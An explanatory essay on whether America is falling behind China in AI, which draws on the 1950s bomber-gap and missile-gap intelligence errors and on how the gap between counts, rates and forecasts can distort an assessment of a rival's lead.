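# Is America falling behind China in AI? Past "gap" scares and how to measure a lead

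## What it means to be behind, and who says America is

Since about 2017, American officials, executives and commentators have warned that China is overtaking the United States in artificial intelligence, or has already done so. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, has said that such warnings risk repeating the "bomber-missile gap" error. In the 1950s, many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was outbuilding them in long-range bombers and then in nuclear missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and a writer in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, now calls it "a bald fiction". Bird writes in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA publication, that Kennedy, by then president, received intelligence estimates in 1961 that the gap was a myth. A *gap scare* is a widely believed warning, later found to be false or much exaggerated, that a rival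 has taken or will soon take a dangerous lead.

Shanahan set up and led two Pentagon organisations for putting AI into military use, Project Maven and the Joint AI Center. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)*, submitted to a Senate forum, Shanahan (2023) "firmly" dismissed the notion that the United States had "lost" the AI race. He argued that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had much the same trouble as the Pentagon in spreading AI through its ranks. He added that America "cannot afford to slow down", so he disputes the claim that the country is behind while accepting that the competition matters.

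### The warnings, 2017 to 2026

Much of the American alarm starts from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, released on 20 July 2017. In the English version by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan' (2017)*, the goals were for Chinese AI to be "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020 and world-leading in some technologies by 2025, and for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The plan also set targets for the size of the core AI industry: 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030.

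These were goals for the next thirteen years, and the drafters acknowledged that China was still behind developed countries overall. They ranked China second in the world in AI papers and patents and claimed a lead in voice and visual recognition. But they said it lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. The 2030 goal is also softer in some translations than in others. The state-owned newspaper China Daily, in *人工智能规划(réngōngzhìnéng guīhuà)* (2017), rendered it as becoming "one of the major" AI centres. The Chinese adjective, *zhuyao*, can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles to distinguish "the main" from "a major".

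The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, turned the intention into an official American forecast. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and its fifteen members included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. After two years of work, they produced a report of some 750 pages. They wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to surpass the United States as the world's AI leader in the next decade "if current trends do not change", as quoted in Axios's *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). They also wrote that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, in a passage reproduced in ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*.

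The commissioners were more guarded about where the United States stood in 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". Hudson (2021) reported in *NSCAI Commissioners on the Importance of AI* that commissioners at a public event that April said the United States had a slim lead that was shrinking fast. They were claiming that the country was still ahead but might fall behind by about 2031. The bluntest line in the chairs' letter, that America "is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", came with a complaint about how slowly Washington was adopting AI, which could be true however fast China was moving.

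Some commentators went further and claimed that America was already behind. An opinion article in Air Force Times, *When it comes to military AI, there is no second place* (2024), urged Congress to fund military AI, arguing that "in many respects, China is already ahead". The article supported this claim mainly with facts about ships.

The Trump administration described AI as a race still in progress. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) has an epigraph in which the president calls on the country to "achieve and maintain" unchallenged technological dominance, which leaves unclear whether the country already has it. The first line of the main text, as quoted by Asia Times, describes America as racing other countries for "global dominance" in AI, and the plan goes on to compare the contest with the space race. The plan does not say in either passage that China is ahead.

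Through the summer of 2026, officials mostly described falling behind China as a future risk, and their warnings assumed that America still led. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Two days later, *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) described Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks as worried that China was eroding the American lead. In August, Keith Krach, a former State Department official, told Compton that the United States still led but by a shrinking margin (Compton, 2026, *China narrows America's AI lead as Huawei expands its global tech footprint*).

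In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China issued a narrow warning about the present. It concerned *open-weight models*, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. (With a closed model, customers can only send requests to the developer's servers.) The committees found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy, and that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. The Select Committee announced the findings under the headline *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

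Yet the same committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. If they are right, Chinese developers were behind in whatever they had to copy. The report therefore claims that America trails in one class of product but implies that it leads in the underlying technology.

### Four things a country can be ahead in

The House committees' two findings are compatible because "ahead" has several meanings. It can refer to inputs such as money, skilled people and chips. The input mentioned most in arguments about AI is *compute*, the computing power developers use to train and run their models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. "Ahead" can also refer to research output, such as papers and patents, in which Chinese planners ranked their country second in 2017.

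Being behind can also mean that a country's best model is less capable than another's. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and a country leads "at the frontier" when its best model beats everyone else's. The usual evidence is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks, such as math problems or programming jobs, that testers use to score and compare models.

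The last way to be behind is in using AI, whether in the economy or in the armed forces. A country can easily lead in capability but not in use. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* put Chinese open models months behind the best American ones, and argued that a lead of that size means almost nothing militarily because armed forces take years to absorb a new technology. Shanahan also judged by use when he denied that America had lost, comparing how well the two militaries were fielding AI rather than whose laboratories had the better model.

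A single paper from early 2026 is enough to show a split lead. Ngor Luong is an analyst at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which monitors economic relations with China for Congress. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, compared the two countries on several measures at once:

- **Money.** Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion of capital investment in AI in 2025, against less than $40 billion by China's main cloud companies. (Another estimate, from Bank of America, put the Chinese total as high as $98 billion.)
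- **Compute.** The largest American training run in the comparison, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The largest Chinese one, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, took 1.5 × 10²⁵, or about a thirty-third as many.
- **Best model.** The top American closed models were slightly ahead on most measures. On one composite index, though, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 47 points, at a quarter of the price.
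- **Uptake of open models.** Alibaba's Qwen family had the largest following on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, where developers had posted over 100,000 modified versions of it.

The United States led in investment by roughly nine to one on the lower estimate of Chinese investment, or under four to one on the higher. It led by thirty-three to one in the size of the biggest training run, and its best model was slightly better than China's, but it trailed in the spread of open models. Accurate figures from the paper could therefore be used to support either "America leads in AI" or "China leads in AI."

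Some of these measures are also weaker evidence than others. The number of modified versions of Qwen shows that developers like to tinker with it, but not how much revenue it earns or how much it is used each day. Inputs also don't turn into outputs at a fixed rate, since a thirty-three-fold advantage in compute went with only a slight advantage in capability. Some of the split may be deliberate. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes it both to constraints on Chinese industry and to Beijing's policy priorities, which together have pushed Chinese developers to compete on things other than having the single best model. Luong leaves open how much of this is preference and how much is making do with fewer chips.

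### Counts, rates and forecasts

Whatever is being measured, a claim about it can be a count, a rate or a forecast. A *count* is how much exists at a given date, a *rate* is how fast that number is changing, and a *forecast* is a number for a later date, based on assumptions about the rate. People in past scares often confused them. In the classic case, the missile gap, much of the public mistook a forecast of Soviet production for a count of missiles.

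Some invented figures show how much can go wrong in the slide. Suppose country A has 100 data centres and adds 20 percent a year, while country B has 20 and adds 50 percent a year. B is growing far faster, so "B is catching up" is true as a statement about rates. But after a year A has 120 and B has 30, and the difference between them has *widened* from 80 to 90. If both rates hold, the number of years until B draws level is

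T = ln(A/B) ÷ ln((1 + b)/(1 + a)),

where A and B are the starting counts and a and b the yearly growth rates. Here that gives ln 5 ÷ ln 1.25, or about 7.2 years. Now let B's growth fall to 25 percent after the third year, as growth from a small base often does. The crossing moves from the eighth year to the twenty-seventh. Nothing about the count today has changed, and three years of data fit both futures equally well.

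The Air Force Times article mixes different kinds of measure and moves from ships to AI. It reports that China's navy overtook America's in size between 2015 and 2020 (a count) and grew by 30 ships in the latest year (a rate), and that China has a much larger shipbuilding industry (an input). These are good reasons to think that China is ahead in ships. The article extends the argument to AI by citing "civil-military fusion", Beijing's policy of having civilian industry serve the armed forces, and by assuming that whatever speeds up shipyards will also speed up military AI. That may be so, but it is an inference, because the ship figures don't measure military AI.

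Most of the 2026 warnings are about the rate at which China is catching up. The Associated Press wrote that China "appears to be erasing the U.S. lead" in a story that ABC News ran as *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Chinese state media reported the same trend as good news. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (Sun, 2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That figure is a snapshot of test scores, and its meaning depends on the test. If the last few points on a benchmark are the hardest to win, closing a 3 percent gap may take a lot of work. Snapshots also go out of date quickly. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by the middle of September, according to the Associated Press.

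The commission's 2021 warning is hard to mark right or wrong because it was a conditional forecast. The decade it covers ends in about 2031. If China has not taken the lead by then, the commissioners can reply that the trends changed, perhaps because Washington listened to them. Testing the warning would require knowing which trends the commission meant and how far it expected each to continue, and the phrase "current trends" specifies neither.

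### Two ways to be wrong

A government judging a rival's strength can see a lead that does not exist or miss one that does. Sceptics of the AI warnings have the missile gap in mind and fear the first error. A false alarm in one country can waste money and also help to cause the build-up it describes. Shanahan told the senators that exaggerated claims about AI, together with ignorance of what other states' militaries had achieved, were feeding "a dangerous cycle of mutual suspicion", with Chinese and American leaders each convinced that the other side was racing ahead. He feared that both would therefore rush untested and possibly unsafe systems into service.

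The chairmen of the two House committees fear that the United States will overlook a real threat. Their precedent is Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. The House Intelligence Committee warned in 2012 that the equipment was a threat to American networks, but carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove it. The parallel is imperfect, because Washington had a warning in 2012 and was slow to act on it. But it does show that dismissing an alarm about Chinese technology can be expensive.

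An analyst who demands firmer proof before declaring a rival ahead will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real leads. Reducing both errors at once requires more information, and Shanahan's first recommendation to the Senate was to gather it. He wanted the intelligence agencies to keep up "net assessments", side-by-side comparisons of the United States with China and Russia, covering every critical element of AI technology, the money behind each, and how the rival armed forces were reorganising to use AI.

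## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1955 to 1961

Both scares that Shanahan had in mind grew out of secret forecasts. In the mid-1950s the United States had no satellites and almost no spies inside the Soviet Union, but its officials wanted to know how many nuclear weapons the Soviets could deliver against American targets, both immediately and several years ahead. They got their answers from *National Intelligence Estimates* (NIEs), formal joint judgments of the US intelligence agencies. The CIA's director submitted each estimate. The intelligence branches of the State Department, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Joint Staff contributed to it, and any of them could dissent in a footnote. The government has since declassified many of the estimates, so anyone can compare the forecasts with what the Soviet Union built.

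### Ten bombers over Moscow

The bomber gap started with an air display in Moscow in 1955. The year before, Western observers had got their first look at the M-4, a four-engined jet bomber that they code-named Bison and thought comparable with the American B-52. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a chapter of official history, the Soviets apparently flew the same ten Bisons around the reviewing stand in different formations, and the observers believed they had seen at least 20. Analysts then scaled the figure up. Some aircraft in any air force are always under repair, so 20 in the air suggested as many as 40 in the inventory. The ten were probably all the Bisons in existence. (Accounts of the display vary. A post on Arms Control Wonk (2012) has ten bombers of two types passing six times.)

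The count was therefore about four times too high, and analysts based a forecast on it. The historian Fred Kaplan explained at the JFK Library forum *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that they used the square footage of Soviet bomber factories to estimate how many aircraft the plants could produce. In March 1956 the agencies put the Soviet force at about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, a turboprop bomber that had first appeared the previous July. They expected 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by the middle of 1959, a more than ninefold increase in the heavy bomber fleet.

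That estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956), called its evidence "incomplete and sometimes even fragmentary" and said that where evidence was missing, it relied on judgments about what Soviet leaders would think they needed. A Soviet leader who meant to destroy America's nuclear forces would need many long-range bombers, and Soviet industry could build them, so the analysts assumed it would. They added that they could not say "with confidence" that the Soviets would have these forces in 1959.

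Soviet bomber production never came close to the American forecasts. The CIA's historians put total Bison production at fewer than 100, and higher counts put it at about 125. About 100 Bears stayed in service through the Cold War. Soviet commanders seem never to have been satisfied with the Bison, and by the late 1950s they had decided to concentrate on missiles.

In Washington, the alarm changed B-52 production targets more than actual production. In 1956, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson raised the target from 17 a month to 20, when Boeing was making about six. Shortly afterward, the Air Force told a Senate subcommittee that the Soviet Union was building Bear and Bison bombers faster than the United States was building B-52s. The following year, Wilson cut the target to 15 and said American intelligence had overestimated Soviet output, according to Time's *Defense Airplane Slowdown*. He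 also wanted the Air Force to have fewer old models when an improved B-52 arrived.

By then the White House had photographs from the U-2, a CIA spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. The plane made five flights over the Soviet Union in June and July 1956. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviets had almost 100 Bisons, but the photographs covered nine bomber bases and showed none, according to the CIA's history of the U-2, excerpted in the C&E Museum's *The End of the Bomber Gap*. The White House could now turn down requests for extra B-52s, but it could not tell Congress why because the flights were secret. The public argument therefore continued even though the evidence had settled it.

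The argument also continued inside the government. The photographs had disproved a bomber count, but in November 1957, sixteen months after the flights, the agencies still expected 400 to 600 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers in 1960. The next annual estimate lowered that forecast to between 100 and 200. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son, compares the two forecasts and records how the services had divided over the 1957 figures. The Army and the Joint Staff thought them too high, the Navy accepted only the bottom of the range, and the Air Force thought they left out the tankers and so understated the total.

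The forecast lasted partly because analysts allowed for bombers they might have missed but not for bombers that might not exist. The CIA's May 1957 memo *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* noted that its current figures came from observed deliveries and advised readers to treat them as minimums. That was sensible caution for any single figure, but making only that allowance every time produces consistent overestimates.

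### Sputnik and the first missile estimates

Kaplan argued that when the bombers failed to appear, analysts concluded that Moscow had put its money into missiles instead, not that the Soviets were less ambitious than they had thought. In his account, they carried over the same number, 500, from bombers to missiles.

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet government announced that it had tested an *intercontinental ballistic missile* (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead between continents, against which there was no defence. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and on 3 November a second, much heavier one. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* describes Sputnik as "a psychological shock" for the American public. Intelligence analysts used the satellites' weights to estimate how far Soviet rockets could carry a warhead. A rocket that could launch the first satellite,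 which weighed 185 pounds, could also send a 2,000-pound warhead about 4,000 nautical miles. The second satellite weighed 1,120 pounds, and one type of rocket able to lift it could send the same warhead 5,000 to 6,000 miles, far enough to reach all the important American targets from well inside Soviet territory.

The agencies made that calculation in a special estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (December 1957). They expected the Soviets to have up to ten prototype missiles ready for use sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The Soviets could have 100 about a year after that, and 500 "two or at most three years" after the first ten. A briefing paper, the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, gave the date for 500 missiles as mid-1960 to mid-1962.

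All this rested on four launches from one test range, two of which had put satellites into orbit. The Joint Staff's intelligence chief thought the other two had been rehearsals for the satellite launches, and that the estimate's ICBM test programme had not yet begun. The Army's intelligence chief dissented on range, because he believed the Soviets would first field a smaller missile that reached 3,800 to 4,500 miles. The drafters had "arbitrarily" defined a "substantial" force as 500 missiles, and then worked out how soon Soviet industry could supply them. Nobody dissented from that figure, perhaps because it was not really a forecast.

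In August 1958 the agencies moved the dates back a little, to 1959 for the first ten missiles, 1960 for 100, and 1961 or at the latest 1962 for 500. They admitted in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* that they had no direct evidence of Soviet preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs. In a footnote, they explained that the numbers measured Soviet capacity and were not an estimate of "probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles". When officials re-examined the evidence that November, they repeated the warning and called the threat up to that point "largely psychological" (CIA 1958).

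John Eisenhower left out the footnote containing this caveat when he summarized the finding for the White House. He wrote that the Soviets "could have in their inventory 500 ICBMs in 1962", or possibly in 1961. Although he kept the word "could", a reader would naturally take the sentence as a guess about how many missiles the Soviets would have, when it was about how many their factories could produce.

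The number mattered because ten missiles could destroy cities, but 500 fired without warning might also wipe out the airfields of Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, before its aircraft could take off. The United States was planning to put missiles into hardened sites that would be much more difficult to destroy, but most of those would not be ready until after 1961. Officials therefore feared that for a year or two around 1961, the Soviets might be able to disarm the country, or blackmail it by threatening to do so.

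### From factories to launchers, 1959 to 1961

During 1959 the agencies began to ask what the Soviets were likely to build, as well as what they could build, because the Soviets had made fewer test flights than expected. The best account of this change is *Closing the Missile Gap*, by two CIA officers, Parkinson and Potter. A panel of outside missile experts met in November 1958, after ten Soviet tests, and expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, there had been only 15. A crash programme would have involved more tests, so the panel judged the Soviet programme "deliberate".

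The resulting estimate, which the agencies approved in February 1960, was the first to forecast missiles on launchers, ready to fire, instead of missiles in stock. Its text, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, shows the agencies' reasoning. They first calculated that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to be very confident of crippling the American bomber bases. That would take a crash programme, and they saw no sign of one. They then assumed that Moscow wanted a smaller force, large enough to deter an attack and to strike first if war seemed certain, and put this at 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The low end also matched what one Soviet factory could produce, and the high end what two could. No analyst had yet identified an operational launch site.

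The dissents were now about numbers. The Army and the Navy chose about 140 missiles, while the State Department, the Joint Staff and the Air Force leaned towards 200. For later years the Air Force made its own forecast of 385 missiles on launchers in mid-1962, 640 in 1963 and 880 in 1964. Its intelligence chief thought the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" rather than just deterrence, and he worked out the force that aim would require.

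By August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a single forecast, so they printed three. The CIA's director forecast 400 Soviet missiles for mid-1963, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The paper had 36 dissenting footnotes.

In 1959 the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop cited "classified intelligence" that the Soviet Union would have as many as 1,500 missiles by 1963, against 130 for the United States. These figures come from an encyclopedia article, *Missile gap*, rather than from the column itself. If the article reports them correctly, Alsop's Soviet figure was nearly double the largest official forecast for that year, the Air Force's 800 missiles in stock.

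In the table below, the Soviet launcher counts are those that Parkinson and Potter took from later analysis. The American figures are approximate.

| Forecast | Soviet ICBMs expected | Soviet launchers in fact | US ICBMs in service when it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 100 by mid-1959 to mid-1960; 500 by mid-1960 to mid-1962 | 4 in mid-1960, 4 in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 | None |
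| August 1958 | 100 in 1960; 500 in 1961 or 1962 | 4 in mid-1960, 4 in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 | None |
| Alsop, 1959 | Up to 1,500 by 1963 | 91 in mid-1963 | First unit that year |
| February 1960 | 140–200 on launchers in mid-1961 | 4 | A handful |
| August 1960 | 200, 400 or 700 in mid-1963 | 91 | A dozen at most |
| June 1961 | 50–100 in mid-1961 | 4 | A few dozen |
| September 1961 | 10–25 at that date | 4 in mid-1961 | A few dozen |

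The first two forecasts count missiles and the later official ones count launchers, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but this difference is too small to matter given the size of the errors. The lowest official figure for mid-1961 in the February 1960 estimate was 35 times the true one. Bird concludes that the gap was in America's favour by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

### Why the numbers were wrong

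The deepest mistake was to infer what the Soviets had decided to build from what they could build. Their first ICBM, which American analysts called the SS-6, was reliable but enormous. It needed a huge supporting installation and burned a super-cold fuel that crews could not store in the rocket for long. Soviet leaders seem to have decided in 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better missile. They kept launching the SS-6, partly because it was an excellent rocket for the space programme, and American analysts took the continued tests as a sign that deployment was coming. Parkinson and Potter say this was a natural conclusion from the evidence available.

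Money was another reason for Soviet restraint. At the JFK Library forum, the historian Timothy Naftali described records of Politburo meetings in which leaders discussed how many floors to put on apartment blocks and worried about collapsing balconies. He said that in late 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to cut his conventional forces and spend more on consumers, relying on missiles that would take years to develop. American estimators had assumed an enemy with a single goal and no competing demands on its budget.

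Khrushchev hid this weakness by boasting. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. Four months later CIA analysts, in a paper on Soviet public statements, accepted the claim as fact. Khrushchev may have known what the Americans believed. According to John Prados, another historian at the forum, Soviet intelligence had recruited William Whalen, an Army colonel on the staff of the Joint Chiefs who had access to the estimates. Khrushchev hoped to look too strong to push around, but his bluff was so convincing that it helped persuade the United States to arm.

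American intelligence might have recognized the bluff sooner if it could have seen more of the Soviet Union. The U-2 photographed the test ranges, but not most of the places where the Soviets might have put missiles. President Eisenhower, worried about Soviet protests, halted the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. He later allowed them again, and on 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down the pilot Francis Gary Powers on a mission to photograph suspected ICBM sites. That ended the flights over Soviet territory.

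In the CIA's internal review, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), Howard Stoertz wrote that analysts had refused to treat a lack of firm evidence as proof that there were no missiles. This is usually right, because an incomplete search can't rule them out, but it also lets a forecast survive any number of failed searches. Early in 1960, a working group reviewed about 95 places where the Air Force and others suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the test range that was already known and rated none of the others as probable, but the Air Force responded that the missiles must be somewhere else.

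A better test was to look for the construction that a large missile force would require. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles in the United States. He estimated that a Soviet force of 500 would need up to half a million construction workers and many factories. The Soviets might hide a launch pad in a forest, but they were much less likely to hide an effort on that scale from every source at once. Inlow and his colleague Edward Proctor therefore saw the lack of such signs as evidence against a large force, though not enough to overturn the estimates.

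Budget interests also influenced the estimates. A large Soviet missile force was an argument for more American bombers and missiles, which the Air Force would own. Bird observes that the worst exaggerations came from the service with most to gain from them. But the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for the same money and had reason to prefer low numbers, so their more accurate figures don't show that they had better evidence. Self-interest might explain the difference between the Air Force's figure of 185 missiles in mid-1961 and the Army's 140, but it can't explain the error that all the agencies shared, since the Soviets had only four.

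That shared error came more from a widespread belief about Soviet aims. Kaplan said that nearly everyone in American intelligence thought Moscow wanted to be able to strike first. A force of a dozen missiles made no sense for that purpose, so analysts who suspected the number was small were reluctant to write it down. They were also under pressure to produce a number. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, dictated a note for the CIA's director. He wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was so "fragmentary and equivocal" that "we would prefer to pass over it completely". But the ICBM was too important to leave out. American planners needed a figure, and would have supplied their own if the agencies had declined to give one.

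Kent also separated what the agencies knew well from what they hardly knew at all. Their monitoring stations caught nearly every successful Soviet test. In a supplement from early 1960, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, they could list 25 long-range firings but could not say when the first missiles had become ready for use. From the tests they could describe the rocket, its range and its likely warhead with some confidence. This good evidence that the weapon worked made guesses about how many there were seem better founded.

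### Satellites, a spy and a slow correction

In August 1960, three months after the Soviets shot down Powers, the first successful flight of Corona, a secret American photographic satellite, returned 20 pounds of film. It gave the analysts more usable coverage of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but they took in far more ground, and that was what the problem required. To show that the Soviets had missiles, one clear photograph of a launch site would have been enough. To show that they did not have hundreds, the analysts had to look at every region where hundreds might be. (Analysts now use satellite pictures to study data centres too, although a building's roof reveals less about its contents.)

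A few weeks later, in October 1960, a new Soviet missile exploded on the launch pad, killing Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the rocket forces, and many others. Moscow Radio said Nedelin had died in an air crash. CIA analysts pieced the story together over the following months from a flurry of flights to the test range, a three-month halt in testing and reports from informants. When tests resumed in February 1961, the analysts saw that the Soviets were developing a smaller missile with storable fuel, later known as the SS-7. The estimates had assumed that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 widely, which was much less likely if they were already testing its replacement.

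Meanwhile Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, had offered his services to the CIA and the British. Over two years he gave them about 5,000 pages of Russian documents, including a top-secret bulletin for officers of the missile forces. In a May 1961 report based on his first meetings with Western officers, he called the missile gap a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted the world to believe in a huge ICBM programme that barely existed yet. Penkovsky also warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles, because the whole economy was working towards them. On reading the report, Inlow thought the earlier evidence from three years of urgent collection "really hadn't been much".

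The agencies corrected their estimate in stages. In June 1961 they cut their figure for that summer to between 50 and 100 launchers. The Air Force insisted on at least 120, and only the Army and Navy, which said "a few", came close to the right number. More Corona film arrived over the summer and showed two real missile complexes. The outside experts met again in early September and concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 launch pads in operation. On 21 September the agencies lowered their estimate to 10 to 25 in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), and wrote that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50. Four days later, Alsop told his readers that the maximum had fallen from around 200 to "well under 50".

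The agencies took three years and nine months to correct the missile forecast, from the December 1957 estimate to the one in September 1961. About a year of that came after the first satellite film. Correcting the bomber forecast had taken nearly as long, from the 1955 display to the estimate at the end of 1958. In both cases, better evidence arrived well before the agencies fully accepted it, and the service with the highest figures was the last to do so.

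### What Kennedy knew in 1960

Kennedy used the phrase "missile gap" in the Senate in August 1958, in what may be its first recorded appearance, and blamed the Eisenhower administration for letting the country fall behind. Democrats stood to gain from the charge, but they didn't invent it. In 1959 Eisenhower's own defense secretary, Neil McElroy, had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress in January 1960 that there was no gap, because intelligence estimates were now based on what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. It sounded to suspicious senators as if the administration had changed its method of counting in an election year. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired a joint hearing a week later, said he wanted to find out why.

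Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the common defence that Kennedy had no access to the secret evidence until he became president. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, briefed Kennedy for over two hours on 23 July 1960, and his running mate, Johnson, five days later. Both briefings covered Soviet missiles. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department.

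Kennedy did not necessarily know the gap was false. Dulles could not have told him so at the July 1960 briefing, because Dulles did not believe it himself. Nine days later, the agencies issued an estimate in which Dulles's own choice was a Soviet force of 400 missiles by mid-1963. Day accepts that Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force until satellites had covered the empty parts of Siberia late in 1961. The charge against Kennedy depends on what he claimed. Saying in the autumn of 1960 that the Soviets *already* had a large lead contradicted the agencies, most of which agreed that Moscow had "a few—say 10" missiles in place, but saying that the Soviets might soon take a dangerous lead repeated the official forecast. Day suggests that historians compare Kennedy's speeches before and after the July briefing to see whether he toned down his language, which would be a fairer test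 than asking whether he turned out to be right.

As president, Kennedy could joke about the missile gap. On a White House recording, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, blamed the "myth" on emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon, and Kennedy said he was one of those who had spread it, "a patriotic and misguided man". Later in the conversation, he suggested that the Eisenhower administration had also helped create the story. He then asked for a study of how it had happened.

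### Did the scare build the American arsenal?

The United States later built about a thousand Minuteman missiles. Historians disagree about how much the false alarm was to blame, but there is a good case that it was a cause. According to Bird, the Soviet successes of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Kennedy asked Congress to accelerate the missile programmes in March 1961, six months before the estimates of Soviet missiles fell sharply. The popular historian Gresham writes that McNamara wanted to match the size of the new American force to the Soviet one, but had to rely on wildly inflated figures from Strategic Air Command, which was pressing for some 10,000 Minutemen.

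Other evidence suggests that the missile gap scare mattered less. Sputnik and the Soviet ICBM test were real, and Ryan and Keeley trace the change in American priorities to the shock of Sputnik. Stoertz held that the estimates "contributed to" the crisis but did not cause it. He gave more weight to the Soviet surge in rocketry and to the way politicians compared forecasts of Soviet strength with American plans. The timing of the Minuteman decision also counts against the scare as a cause. McNamara settled the force's final size years after September 1961, when he knew that the United States was ahead, and he gave the generals about a tenth of what they had wanted.

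The scare therefore explains the early haste better than it explains the eventual total. By the time the alarm proved false, programmes that began in alarm had factories, contracts and supporters in Congress, so a revised estimate was unlikely to end them. The revised estimate also did not mean that the Soviet force would stay small. Soviet launchers rose from four in mid-1961 to 91 two years later, the start of the build-up that Penkovsky had predicted. American analysts, after years of overestimating Soviet forces, went on to underestimate this build-up.

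## Soviet missiles after 1961: underestimates, then Team B

A few years before the bomber and missile gap scares, American intelligence underestimated Soviet progress toward an atomic bomb. So although Americans exaggerated the Soviet threat in those two scares, they do not always overestimate a rival.

### The first Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecast back to October 1946, when analysts expected a bomb sometime between 1950 and 1953. Over the next three years they narrowed their forecast to the late end of that range, which made it less accurate. According to the National Security Archive, they repeated the 1953 date after the bomb had been tested, three days before President Truman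 announced the test.

The analysts thought the Soviets were short of uranium. The United States controlled nearly all the world's high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. Prewar geological surveys also suggested that Soviet reserves were small.

There was good evidence against this view. From December 1946, a chemical engineer in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that a factory there was making extremely pure calcium, which the Soviets could use to refine uranium. The factory was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal, while the whole United States made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. CIA analysts understood what the calcium was for and inferred that the Soviets were building two large reactors. But they trusted the old surveys more, and concluded that the Soviets lacked the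 ore for such a project and that it must be going badly. In fact, the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals.

The analysts also based their timetable on the American bomb project. In June 1947 they calculated a "worst case" in which the Soviets progressed as fast as the Americans had, which made January 1950 the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets beat that date by four months. They had spies, captured German scientists and the knowledge that an atomic bomb could work.

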